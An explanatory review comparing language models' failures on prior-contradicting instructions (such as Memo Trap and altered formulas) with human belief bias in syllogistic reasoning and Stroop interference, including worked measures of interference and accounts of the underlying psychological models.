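# Language model failures on instructions that contradict learned expectations, compared with human belief bias and Stroop interference

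## What happens when an instruction contradicts what a model has learned?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Models usually follow instructions given in ordinary language, but they fail more often when the correct result differs from what training has made most likely, even if the instruction is clear and easy.

When an instruction contradicts a familiar phrase, language models often complete the phrase as usual. Memo Trap, a test described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), asks a model for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", but many models write "fonder", as in the proverb. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Memo Trap phrases for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,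 a small model that Meta released in 2024. Without an instruction about the last word, the model gave the usual ending to 624 phrases. With the instruction restored, it still gave only the usual ending on 67.0% of those phrases, and gave only the requested ending on 30.1%.

A *prior* is what a model or person expects, from training or experience, before reading an instruction. A *prior-contradicting instruction* is a clear instruction whose correct answer differs from the one the prior favours. People make errors that look related to models' failures on these instructions. In belief bias, a person judges an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. In Stroop interference, an automatic response, such as reading the word "red", slows or disrupts an instructed one, such as naming the blue ink the word is printed in. This resemblance raises the questions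 of how far it goes, what causes it, and what the failures mean for anyone who relies on a model to follow instructions.

### Where the prior comes from

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, an automatic procedure runs the model over a vast collection of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of one) that came next. Since "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always precedes "fonder", the model learns to give "fonder" a very high probability there without anyone writing a rule about proverbs.

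It is less obvious why this expectation should matter once an instruction has made a single answer right. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the output as text regardless of the request. The term before it measures how well the request fits that output. If only one output fits, this term should be zero for every other output, and the prior should have no effect. But a real model only estimates the fit and gives wrong outputs a little probability, so the prior still affects which output is most likely.

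Suppose, for illustration, that by the model's estimate a request for "heavy" fits the ending "heavy" 100 times better than it fits "fonder", while the proverb ends in "fonder" 10,000 times as often as in "heavy". The product favours "fonder" by 100 to 1, so the model gets the answer wrong even though the instruction raised the odds of "heavy". McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem a model is trained to solve, and do not assume that the model calculates the two terms separately.

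*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out that a model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably carry out requests. Developers therefore add *instruction tuning*, further training on requests paired with good responses, sometimes with human feedback on the model's own answers. This makes compliant text more probable, so it favours "heavy" where pretraining favours "fonder". Both stages adjust the same weights, and therefore the same next-token probabilities, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that an instruction will override a learned expectation.

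Instruction tuning also creates priors. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, trace some failures to the people who write the example responses. These writers keep to tidy formats, correct facts and well-commented code, and a model picks up those conventions while learning to follow instructions. The researchers call the result "cognitive inertia". McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis on the grounds that pretraining is much longer, so their account covers only part of a modern chat model's prior.

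Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and *reasoning models* are specially trained to do this at length. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so a step that restates the required last word can make that word more probable. On the English half of the Inverse IFEval test, the reasoning version of Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.2 out of 100, and the plain version scored 40.3. Reasoning does not necessarily remove the prior, though. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did far better than its predecessors on rare versions of tasks but still did best when the examples and tasks were probable.

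### Six kinds of prior-contradicting instruction

The instructions that researchers have tried fall into roughly six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Prior favours | Instruction requires | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an error exactly | Repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios" | "priors" | "prios" | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Change a stock phrase | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | "fonder" | "heavy" | McKenzie and colleagues |
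| Use a redefined word or symbol | Redefine π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 | 4 | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Do a familiar task under changed rules | Multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, where the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit rule has 9/5 and 32 | 622.4 | 490.2 | McCoy and colleagues |
| Reason from a false premise | Assume that the capital of France is Lyon, then name the capital | Paris | Lyon | Adapted from Lou and colleagues |
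| Break a trained habit of style or format | Give ten pieces of fitness advice with no list and no separate paragraphs | A list | One block of prose | Zhang and colleagues |

Sometimes a model does worse under changed rules because it is less able to carry out a rare procedure, and it produces probable text instead. Lower accuracy alone does not prove that the usual answer has replaced the instructed one. On the altered temperature formula, GPT-4 in 2023 answered 457.6, which is neither the correct result nor the one the usual formula gives. McCoy and colleagues also asked it to decode a message by shifting each letter back 12 places, instead of the 13 common on the internet. It produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with almost no relation to the message.

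A prompt can contain a false premise without telling the model to accept it. The prompt that Lou and colleagues used asserts that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital. A model that answers "Paris" may be correcting a mistake, which many users would prefer. Such a prompt creates a *context–memory conflict*, a disagreement between information in the prompt and information stored in the weights. It becomes a prior-contradicting instruction only if it explicitly tells the model to take the premise as given.

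Ordinary users are most likely to have seen this conflict in a model's writing style. ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users told it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would now comply if users put the ban in their custom instructions setting. Digital Trends cautioned that a request typed into the chat might still fail, and Gizmodo reported that some users still saw em dashes even with the setting in place.

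### Congruent, incongruent and neutral items

To measure the pull of a prior, researchers compare items that differ in what the prior favours. On a *congruent* item it favours the correct answer, on an *incongruent* item it favours a wrong one, and on a *neutral* item it favours neither. Imagine a test in which a model must answer from a short story alone:

- Congruent: in the story snow is white. What colour is the snow?
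- Incongruent: in the story snow is red. What colour is the snow?
- Neutral: in the story the door is red. What colour is the door?

Tests on people use the same design. In a Stroop test, the word "red" may appear in red or blue ink, and a row of blue Xs can serve as the neutral item. In a test of belief bias, the conclusion may be believable, unbelievable or about invented things. Lou and colleagues similarly place a passage before a question that agrees with the model's knowledge, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it.

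If a model does badly on red snow, the prior may have interfered, or the model may just be poor at extracting colours from stories. Only the model's performance on the neutral item, the door, can distinguish these explanations. Farajidizaji and Raina pair a standard instruction (choose the correct option) with a non-standard one (choose an incorrect option), which gives a congruent and an incongruent condition but no neutral one. Their comparison can show that a model fails to switch, but not how much of the failure comes from the prior and how much from the extra difficulty of the unusual request.

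### How to compute interference

Suppose a model answers 200 items of each type and gets 196 congruent items (98%), 184 neutral items (92%) and 140 incongruent items (70%) right.

Interference = neutral accuracy − incongruent accuracy = 92 − 70 = 22 percentage points

The prior also helps on congruent items, where accuracy is 6 points higher than on neutral items (98% versus 92%). Some studies report only the gap between congruent and incongruent items, here 28 points, which combines this 6-point benefit with the 22-point harm on incongruent items. The model also got 8% of neutral items wrong, and those errors have nothing to do with a conflict.

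Accuracy records only which answer came out. A finer measure uses the probabilities behind it. The *log-probability margin* is the log-probability of the instructed answer minus that of the answer the prior favours:

margin = ln P(instructed answer) − ln P(prior's answer)

A positive margin means the instructed answer is the more probable of the two. Suppose the invented model gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and "white" 0.30 on the snow item. The margin is ln(0.60/0.30), or about 0.69. On the door item, it gives "red" 0.80 and "white" 0.01, so the margin is ln(0.80/0.01), or about 4.38. Interference is now the neutral (door) margin minus the incongruent (snow) margin, 4.38 − 0.69 = 3.69.

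If the model always outputs its most probable word, it answers "red" both times, so accuracy is perfect and shows no interference. Yet the familiar colour of snow has cut the odds in favour of the right answer from 80 to 1 down to 2 to 1. This can matter in practice because many applications draw words at random according to their probabilities, and such a system would call the snow white about three times in ten. The margin can reveal interference that accuracy misses, somewhat as response time does for people, who can name an ink colour correctly but slowly.

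Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gives a real case. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the prior's answer is "hospital". The neutral prompts put a bland word such as "class" in place of "doctor" and keep the two answers fixed, so that the general frequency of "forest" and "hospital" does not distort the comparison. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model from 2024, the margin was 8.03 in the conflict prompt and averaged 16.64 over six neutral ones. Interference was thus 8.61, although "forest" remained some 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". (The margin compares only these two words. It does not establish that "forest" beat every other word the model might have produced.)

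### Failures that look similar

A model may miss the instructed answer because it lacks the knowledge or skill to find it, so a raw score can make it look more compliant than it is. In 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina gave the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 180 arithmetic word problems and asked for twice the correct answer. It gave the undoubled answer on only 14.8% of them, but it could solve only 8.7% of the problems under an ordinary instruction. On the problems it could solve, it left the answer undoubled 60.7% of the time, though this figure is rough because it rests on about 16 problems. Reading-comprehension questions give firmer evidence. The same model answered 70.2% of 1,436 questions correctly, and when it was told to choose a wrong option on those questions, it still chose the correct one 95.7% of the time. For the 27-billion-parameter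 model of the same family, the figure was 4.2%.

Refusals are easier to spot because they give neither the learned answer nor the instructed one. Lou and colleagues label them separately, as "neither". Responses to requests for deliberately false answers are harder to classify. *Absurd World* (2026) mentions earlier work in which safety training led models away from what a task required, and a true answer given for that reason looks the same as one given from habit.

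The remaining possibility is that the model misunderstood the request. McKenzie and colleagues had crowd workers check a sample of Memo Trap items, and the workers agreed with the expected answer every time. The instruction is therefore clear to people, but it may still be unclear to a model. Comparing different wordings provides a little more evidence. Across three wordings of the instruction to choose a wrong option, the smallest Qwen3.5 model's failure rate on the reading questions varied by only about 2 points, even though one version told the model to find the correct option and then not select it. On a set of science questions, the rate varied by about 14 points, so misunderstanding may well have contributed to those failures.

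McKenzie and colleagues point out that Memo Trap's scoring could count a model as failing when it would have followed the instruction. The scoring compares the probabilities of "fonder" and "heavy" as the next word, but a model that favours "fonder" might go on to write a longer ending that finishes with "heavy". This cannot explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lou and colleagues let the model keep writing and searched its output for both endings, and in the 67.0% of cases they counted as failures, the requested word did not appear.

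## How do people's beliefs bias their logical judgments?

Researchers who study belief bias ask people to judge whether a conclusion follows from the statements before it, and to ignore whether the conclusion is true. This instruction can contradict a prior, which here is people's knowledge of the world. In a typical experiment, that knowledge favours the wrong answer on half of the items.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements it starts from, are true. The premises themselves can be false. Psychologists mostly test validity with *syllogisms*, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion link three categories. One example is "No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive." This is valid because, if the premises are true, the cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive. The conclusion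 is hard to believe, but that does not affect the argument's validity.

The conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is true, but it does not follow from the same premises. An argument is invalid if there is even one possible case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. That would be the case here if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes also existed.

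### The 1983 experiments

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested four types of argument: valid and invalid arguments, each with either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. The table gives an example of each type, in slightly simplified wording, and the percentage of people who accepted arguments of that type as valid.

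| Type | Example | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
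| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, each student read four passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles, with the premises embedded in them. They were told to take everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. They were right 92% of the time on the congruent items (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) but 27% of the time on the incongruent items, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

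Later accounts often quote only this first experiment, which had the most extreme results. In all three experiments, believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than acceptance of valid ones. In Experiment 1, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments (from 46% to 92%) and by 84 points for invalid ones (from 8% to 92%). The increases were 24 and 53 points in Experiment 2, and 38 and 61 points in Experiment 3, where the difference between the two increases narrowly missed statistical significance. Psychologists call this pattern the *interaction* between logic and belief, and most theories of belief bias are attempts to explain it.

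Evans and colleagues found in Experiment 2 that the bias did not require the passage or having to explain answers. It persisted in a group that saw only the premises and in another that did not have to explain their answers. The experiments had no neutral items, so they cannot show how much believable conclusions raised acceptance and how much unbelievable ones lowered it.

### Why belief matters more for invalid arguments

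One explanation, *selective scrutiny*, is that people examine an argument's logic only when its conclusion seems wrong. If so, they should accept believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument is valid. They did in Experiment 1, at 92% for both, but in the other two experiments they accepted believable conclusions 20 to 24 percentage points more often when the argument was valid.

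Recordings of people thinking aloud also gave little support to the idea that disbelief prompts checking. If it did, people who begin with the conclusion should turn to the premises more often when the conclusion is unbelievable. They did so on 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones, a difference Evans and colleagues judged too small to account for the interaction.

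They also suggested that people may misunderstand logical necessity. The invalid conclusions in their experiments were all possible given the premises, but not guaranteed, and people may fall back on belief when the premises leave a question open. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) tested this in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, using syllogisms whose premises either guaranteed the conclusion or ruled it out. The interaction between belief and validity disappeared, as this explanation predicts.

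That result also fits the theory of *mental models*, which three further experiments by Newstead and colleagues supported. According to this theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds in it. If it does and they find it believable, they accept it. If they find it unbelievable, they look for another situation that would refute it. In the cigarette example, the first situation a person imagines may well include other addictive things, such as alcohol, and then "some addictive things are not cigarettes" looks correct. Only someone who keeps searching will think of a situation in which only cigarettes are addictive. The theory therefore predicts that belief has a strong effect when the premises fit several situations, and a weaker one when they fit only one.

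On the *default-interventionist* view, belief supplies a quick, automatic answer, which slower reasoning sometimes corrects. That reasoning needs working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information briefly), so bias should grow when people have little time, are busy with something else or have less working memory. People should also be able to judge quickly and easily whether a conclusion is believable, without logic interfering.

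*The logic-bias effect* (Howarth, Handley and Walsh, 2015) reviews mixed evidence on how time pressure, mental load and cognitive ability affect belief bias. Time limits and demanding second tasks have increased the bias on syllogisms, and people of higher cognitive ability have resisted it better. But time pressure did not increase the bias on simpler problems, measures of mental capacity do not consistently predict it, and preadolescent children with more working memory gave more biased answers. One possible reason is that using a belief also takes effort, since a person has to recall the relevant knowledge and connect it to the problem.

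### Worse reasoning or a greater readiness to say "valid"?

These explanations mostly assume that belief changes how well people reason. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that it changes only their *response bias*, a general readiness to give one answer, and not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. On their account, people need less evidence to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

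Their argument rests on *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each argument gives a person some impression of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the impressions vary and the two kinds overlap. A person answers "valid" when the impression passes a threshold. The ability to tell the two kinds apart, written d′, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

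d′ = z(acceptance rate for valid arguments) − z(acceptance rate for invalid arguments)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. Imagine a person whose d′ is exactly 1 for all arguments, but whose threshold is one standard deviation lower when the conclusion is believable:

| Conclusion | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1.0 |
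| Unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1.0 |

This person reasons equally well in both rows, even though the gap is larger for unbelievable conclusions. The gap shrinks for believable ones because acceptance of valid arguments is already near 100% and has little room to rise. An interaction like the one from 1983 can therefore appear even if belief affects only the threshold for accepting an argument.

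Whether this applies to real data depends on how acceptance rates change when a person's threshold moves. Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people how confident they were in each answer, which gives several thresholds for the same person. They plotted acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones and found a curve, as signal detection theory predicts. Believable and unbelievable arguments lay on the same curve, so the researchers concluded that accuracy was the same for both. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the confidence scale itself can produce the curve, and that the plot is a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid". If they are right, the gap is a fair measure, and the imaginary person above does reason worse about believable conclusions.

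Another way to control for response bias is to show people two syllogisms side by side and ask which one is valid, because a general tendency to say "valid" doesn't favor either one. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, the effect of belief disappeared with this method. It returned when people could view only one set of premises at a time, with more accurate judgments for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones.

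How believability affects people's logical accuracy seems to depend on the problem and the person. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when people had only ten seconds to answer, and among people of lower cognitive ability. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that effort only corrects a bias, because here belief changed accuracy only when people had the time and ability to reason at length.

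*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants. It modelled individual differences directly because earlier analyses had often combined everyone's answers before fitting a curve, which can distort the curve's shape when people differ. Overall discriminability, a measure similar to d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

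That average combined two groups with different results, at least in the one large study with available scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The 111 people who got at least one right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who got none right had a d′ of 0.49 and 0.55, respectively. So people who tended to think analytically were more accurate overall but lost more accuracy when the conclusion was believable, while the others did poorly on both kinds.

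The response-bias account does not fully explain the 1983 results either. Applying the formula to the percentages from Experiment 2 gives a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. This is only a rough check, because it combines the answers of 64 people who each saw one problem of each type. Still, belief probably affects both how readily people accept conclusions and how accurately they judge them, and it probably reduces accuracy mainly when people try to reason carefully about hard arguments.

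### Can instructions remove the bias?

In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues gave clearer instructions to test whether people show belief bias because they do not realise that they should ignore their beliefs. They told people to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the information given, stressed that every statement in the passage had to be taken as true, and repeated the rule at the end. People still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, almost the same as the 66% in Experiment 2.

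*Debiasing by instruction* (1994) describes three further attempts to reduce belief bias through instructions. Newstead and colleagues had reported that instructions emphasising logical necessity reduced the bias, but it persisted in the first experiment, which used such instructions. The second experiment copied the earlier procedure exactly, including its use of problems with neutral conclusions, and belief again had a significant effect. The third used elaborate instructions that did not specifically mention necessity, and these did reduce the bias. Overall, the paper concludes that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

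Other work suggests that the form of the task matters as much as the amount of explanation. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009) concludes that training in how to evaluate a problem helps only if the required response makes people deliberate consciously. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues reworded the instruction to better convey what the experimenter wanted, and accuracy rose strongly. This suggests misunderstanding causes part of the usual bias. They also note that earlier attempts to reduce the bias often failed and that the successes did not replicate, so their own result needs repeating too.

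Instructions reduced belief bias even less in *conditional* arguments, which start from a statement of the form "if p, then q". People draw fewer conclusions from conditionals that they disbelieve. This is sensible in ordinary life, but it is an error when they have been told to assume that the conditional is true. In 2009, Evans, Handley and Bacon compared people with and without this instruction and found that belief had just as large an effect in both groups. In a second experiment, people of higher ability showed slightly less bias. Time pressure made people draw far fewer conclusions but did not change the size of the bias. The researchers took this as a sign that people have less voluntary control over the influence of belief in conditional reasoning than in syllogisms.

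### When people are told to judge belief instead

In all of these experiments, people judged whether conclusions followed logically, and the researchers measured how much belief interfered. Handley, Newstead and Trippas also tested whether logic interferes with judgments of believability. In the five experiments of *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (2011), people judged either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. For example, the premises might be that all zabs can walk and that whales are zabs, and the conclusion that whales can walk. The conclusion follows, but a person judging believability should reject it.

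Logic interfered with judgments of belief more than belief interfered with judgments of logic. If belief were the fast default, people should find believability easy to judge, and logic should not interfere. The result held when each person received only one kind of instruction, when a cue before each problem showed which judgment to make, and when the cue appeared together with the conclusion. In the later experiments, judgments of belief also took significantly longer than judgments of logic.

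In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) asked whether the difficulty of the logic determines which answer, the logical or the belief-based one, interferes with the other. They gave 45 students 64 short arguments each. Half used *modus ponens* (if p, then q; p; therefore q), which most people find easy. The rest used *modus tollens* (if p, then q; not q; therefore not p), which is harder. The response buttons, marked "valid" and "invalid" or "believable" and "unbelievable", showed students whether to judge the conclusion by logic or by belief. In one modus ponens problem, the premises were that happy children cry and that a certain child is happy, and the conclusion was that the child cries. The correct answer was "valid" by logic and "unbelievable" by belief.

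| Argument | Judgment requested | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Belief | 93% | 63% | 30 points |
| Modus ponens | Logic | 97% | 73% | 24 points |
| Modus tollens | Belief | 91% | 67% | 24 points |
| Modus tollens | Logic | 86% | 69% | 17 points |

With modus ponens, conflict between logic and belief harmed judgments of belief significantly more than judgments of logic. With modus tollens, the harm to the two did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, which used syllogisms, conflict harmed both judgments about equally on the simple ones and harmed judgments of logic more on the most complex ones. Trippas and colleagues explain this with a *parallel-processing* model, in which people begin to evaluate both logic and belief at once, whatever the instruction, and the evaluation that takes less work interferes more with the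 other. The accuracy results fit this model well. The response times in the first experiment support it less, since conflict slowed judgments of logic and belief by similar amounts.

A second task impairs judgments of belief, which also suggests that they aren't automatic. Howarth and colleagues had some people say a random number aloud every second while they worked on the arguments, and this impaired their judgments of both belief and logic. When people did all the problems of one kind together, the extra task impaired judgments of logic more, so logic may still need more of some mental resource. *The logic sense* (Howarth, Handley and Walsh, 2018) added a third possible task, judging the colour or style of the font, which is similar to naming the ink colour in a Stroop test. When people had more responses to hold back, logic interfered more with their judgments of belief.

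The averages in these studies may understate the interference because they exclude some low scorers. Trippas, Thompson and Handley left out two people who got fewer than 40% of the conflict problems right, and Howarth and colleagues left out 17 of the 90 people in their first experiment for scoring below 50%. Excluding them is reasonable if they mixed up the two instructions, but someone who understood the instruction and repeatedly failed to carry it out would have scored just as low.

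### Reasoning from premises known to be false

Some people decline to reason from premises they have not checked themselves. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia. He told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many villagers who had never been to school replied that they had never been there and could not say. The premises were unfamiliar to the villagers but not false, so the interviews show a refusal to reason from the given premises more than an effect of belief on logical judgment.

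In studies from 1988 and 1990, Dias and Harris gave young children premises they knew to be false, such as that all cats bark, and then told them that Rex is a cat. When an adult stated the premises as fact, children of about four to six often answered from what they knew and denied that Rex barks. They followed the premises more often when the adult presented them as make-believe. The children could evidently draw the inference, and the make-believe framing helped them set aside what they knew.

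*A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* similarly proposes that logical instructions help people inhibit what they know about the premises. It predicts that people will accept a false conclusion more readily from clearly false premises than from fairly believable ones. An obviously false premise would signal that real-world knowledge does not apply. The passages in the 1983 experiments were written to read like news and gave no such signal.

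### Is it a mistake to use one's beliefs?

Some psychologists object that the term "belief bias" treats a reasonable habit as an error. People rarely know that a premise is true, and they usually want to know how likely a conclusion is. If inference is a matter of probability, they should consider how strongly they believe the premises.

Take the premises "if it rains, the street will be dry" and "it is raining". Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that it is raining and a 5% chance that the street is dry if it rains. The overall probability that the street is dry must then be between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on how likely a dry street is without rain:

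P(dry) = 0.05 × 0.90 + P(dry if no rain) × 0.10

This person is right to doubt that the street is dry, even though the argument is valid. Under probability theory, a person can doubt the conclusion of a valid argument as long as that doubt is consistent with their doubts about the premises. This consistency is called *coherence*.

Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, tested whether people's judgments are probabilistically coherent. For most of the argument forms, people were coherent more often than expected by chance, whether or not the premises were believable. Their most common error was to doubt arguments with unbelievable premises too much, so disbelief still biased some judgments. Cruz and colleagues conclude that there is no need to assume separate processes for logic and belief.

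The objection is strongest where people may judge the premises for themselves. People who follow an instruction to assume the premises are true can no longer reject a valid conclusion because a premise seems doubtful. In the 1983 experiments, every valid argument with a false conclusion had at least one false premise, so doubts about the premises might have caused errors. But when people thinking aloud worked from the premises to an unbelievable conclusion that did follow, they accepted it 70% of the time. Most of the others who rejected such arguments had started from the conclusion, so Evans and colleagues inferred that odd premises were not the main reason for those rejections.

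## How well do people suppress an automatic response?

Adults naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour nearly always answer correctly, but they take much longer. The first experiments of this kind appear in Stroop (1935), *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*. The experimenter timed students with a stopwatch as they went through sheets of 100 items aloud. In one experiment, 70 students read colour words printed in black and in conflicting colours. In another, 100 students named the colours of solid squares and the ink colours of conflicting colour words.

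| Task | Time without conflict | Time with conflict | Extra time | Errors without conflict | Errors with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the word | 41.0 s | 43.3 s | 2.3 s (5.6%) | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Name the colour | 63.3 s | 110.3 s | 47.0 s (74.3%) | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Conflicting words slowed colour naming by about 20 times as many seconds as conflicting colours slowed reading. Stroop considered the slowdown in reading too small to be reliable. The error rates in the table are his error counts divided by the number of responses.

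Those rates slightly understate how often the students made mistakes, because they cover only the errors left uncorrected. Students were told to correct every mistake while the stopwatch ran, so part of the 47 seconds probably went to saying wrong words and correcting them. Modern versions show one word at a time on a computer and score the first answer. Healthy adults then typically get a few percent of incongruent items wrong. *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect* (MacLeod and MacDonald, 2000) reports that they also take around 100 milliseconds or more longer per item, when naming a plain colour takes roughly 600.

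Congruent items, such as "red" in red ink, speed people up by about 20 milliseconds or less, and that speedup may come from people reading the word by mistake, which gives the right answer quickly because reading is faster than colour naming. MacLeod and MacDonald tested this idea on bilingual people. The English word "red" in red ink sped up the answer "red", but the French word "rouge", which means the same thing, slowed that answer down when it was printed in red ink. A correct answer on a congruent item is therefore weak evidence that a person followed the instruction.

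### Practice can reverse the interference

Stroop attributed the asymmetry to people having far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. In his third experiment, 32 students named the colours of conflicting words 200 times a day for eight days. Their time for 50 items fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. Naming plain colours also became faster, so interference, the difference between the two times, fell by less, from about 21 seconds to 8.

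The same practice slowed reading. Students took 19.4 seconds to read 50 words in conflicting colours before the practice and 34.8 seconds after it. A day later their time fell to 22.0 seconds, so the old habit recovered much faster than the new one had formed.

In 1988, MacLeod and Dunbar controlled the amount of practice from the start by teaching people a skill that nobody had. They assigned a colour name to each of four unfamiliar shapes, so that one shape was called "green", for instance, and people practised naming the shapes in white. At intervals, the researchers showed the shapes in conflicting colours and asked either for the shape's name or for its colour. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, give the results:

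| Practice | Trials per shape | Does colour disturb shape naming? | Does shape disturb colour naming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 72 | Yes | No |
| 5 days | 504 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 days | 2,520 | Much less than before | Yes, strongly |

Psychologists had commonly divided mental processes into *automatic* ones, which are fast and involuntary, and *controlled* ones, which are slow and need attention. The default-interventionist view of belief bias makes a similar division. By the usual tests, colour naming is controlled when it competes with reading, but it looked automatic when it competed with a shape name learned that day. Colour naming itself had not changed, and the result depended on how well practised it was relative to its competitor.

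A habit built this way can last. Grégoire and Poulin-Charronnat (2019), in *Does a non practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time*, report that extensively trained shapes still caused interference three months later. Reading is harder to change. When MacLeod trained people on colour naming for five or ten days, words interfered less with naming colours, but colours did not begin to interfere with reading.

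Speed alone cannot explain these results. If words interfered only because people read them before identifying the colour, then showing the colour first should make it slow their reading. But showing a colour 400 milliseconds before a word did not slow reading. Dunbar and MacLeod turned the words upside down and backwards, which made reading slower than colour naming, and the words still interfered just as much.

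### A model with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how differences in practice could produce this pattern. The network has one pathway for colours and another for words. Each runs from input units through intermediate units to two shared output units, one for the response "red" and one for "green". Every unit has an *activation* between 0 and 1, and every connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

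Training adjusted the weights by backpropagation, which is also used to train language models. The network was trained on words ten times as often as on colours, and never on a word and a colour together. After training, the connections in the word pathway were stronger. The weight from the input unit for the word "red" to its intermediate unit was 2.63, compared with 2.20 for the colour red.

Two further units represent the task, "name the colour" or "read the word". The intermediate units start with a handicap of −4, which leaves them almost unresponsive. Switching on a task unit adds 4 to every intermediate unit in its own pathway and cancels the handicap there. It carries no information about which answer is right. The activation of an intermediate unit then depends on its total input:

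activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−input))

The colour red, when attended, has an input of 2.20 and an activation of 0.90. An unattended word has an input of 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and an activation of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for an unattended colour. So the instruction reduces activity in the irrelevant pathway but does not eliminate it. The word pathway's stronger connections to the output units then widen the difference between words and colours.

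The two pathways meet at the output. Suppose that the network has to name the red ink of the word "green". The colour pathway raises the activation of "red", while what leaks through the word pathway raises "green" and lowers "red". Each response collects evidence in small, noisy steps until one of them reaches a threshold of 1. The average step is:

step = 0.1 × (activation of this response − activation of its strongest rival)

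As an invented example, if "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, the average step is 0.08 and "red" needs about 13 steps. If the conflicting word changes the activations to 0.7 and 0.3, the step falls to 0.04 and "red" still wins but needs 25 steps. This is how the model explains why conflict mostly slows people's responses. The task unit is strong enough to decide which response wins, but not to keep the other one from slowing it.

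With a third pathway for shapes, the model also reproduced the reversal that MacLeod and Dunbar had found. Midway through training, after five days, people showed substantial interference in both directions, but the model showed little. The model was also much slower than people early in training, until Cohen and colleagues added an extra route to represent the deliberate strategies that people use on a new task.

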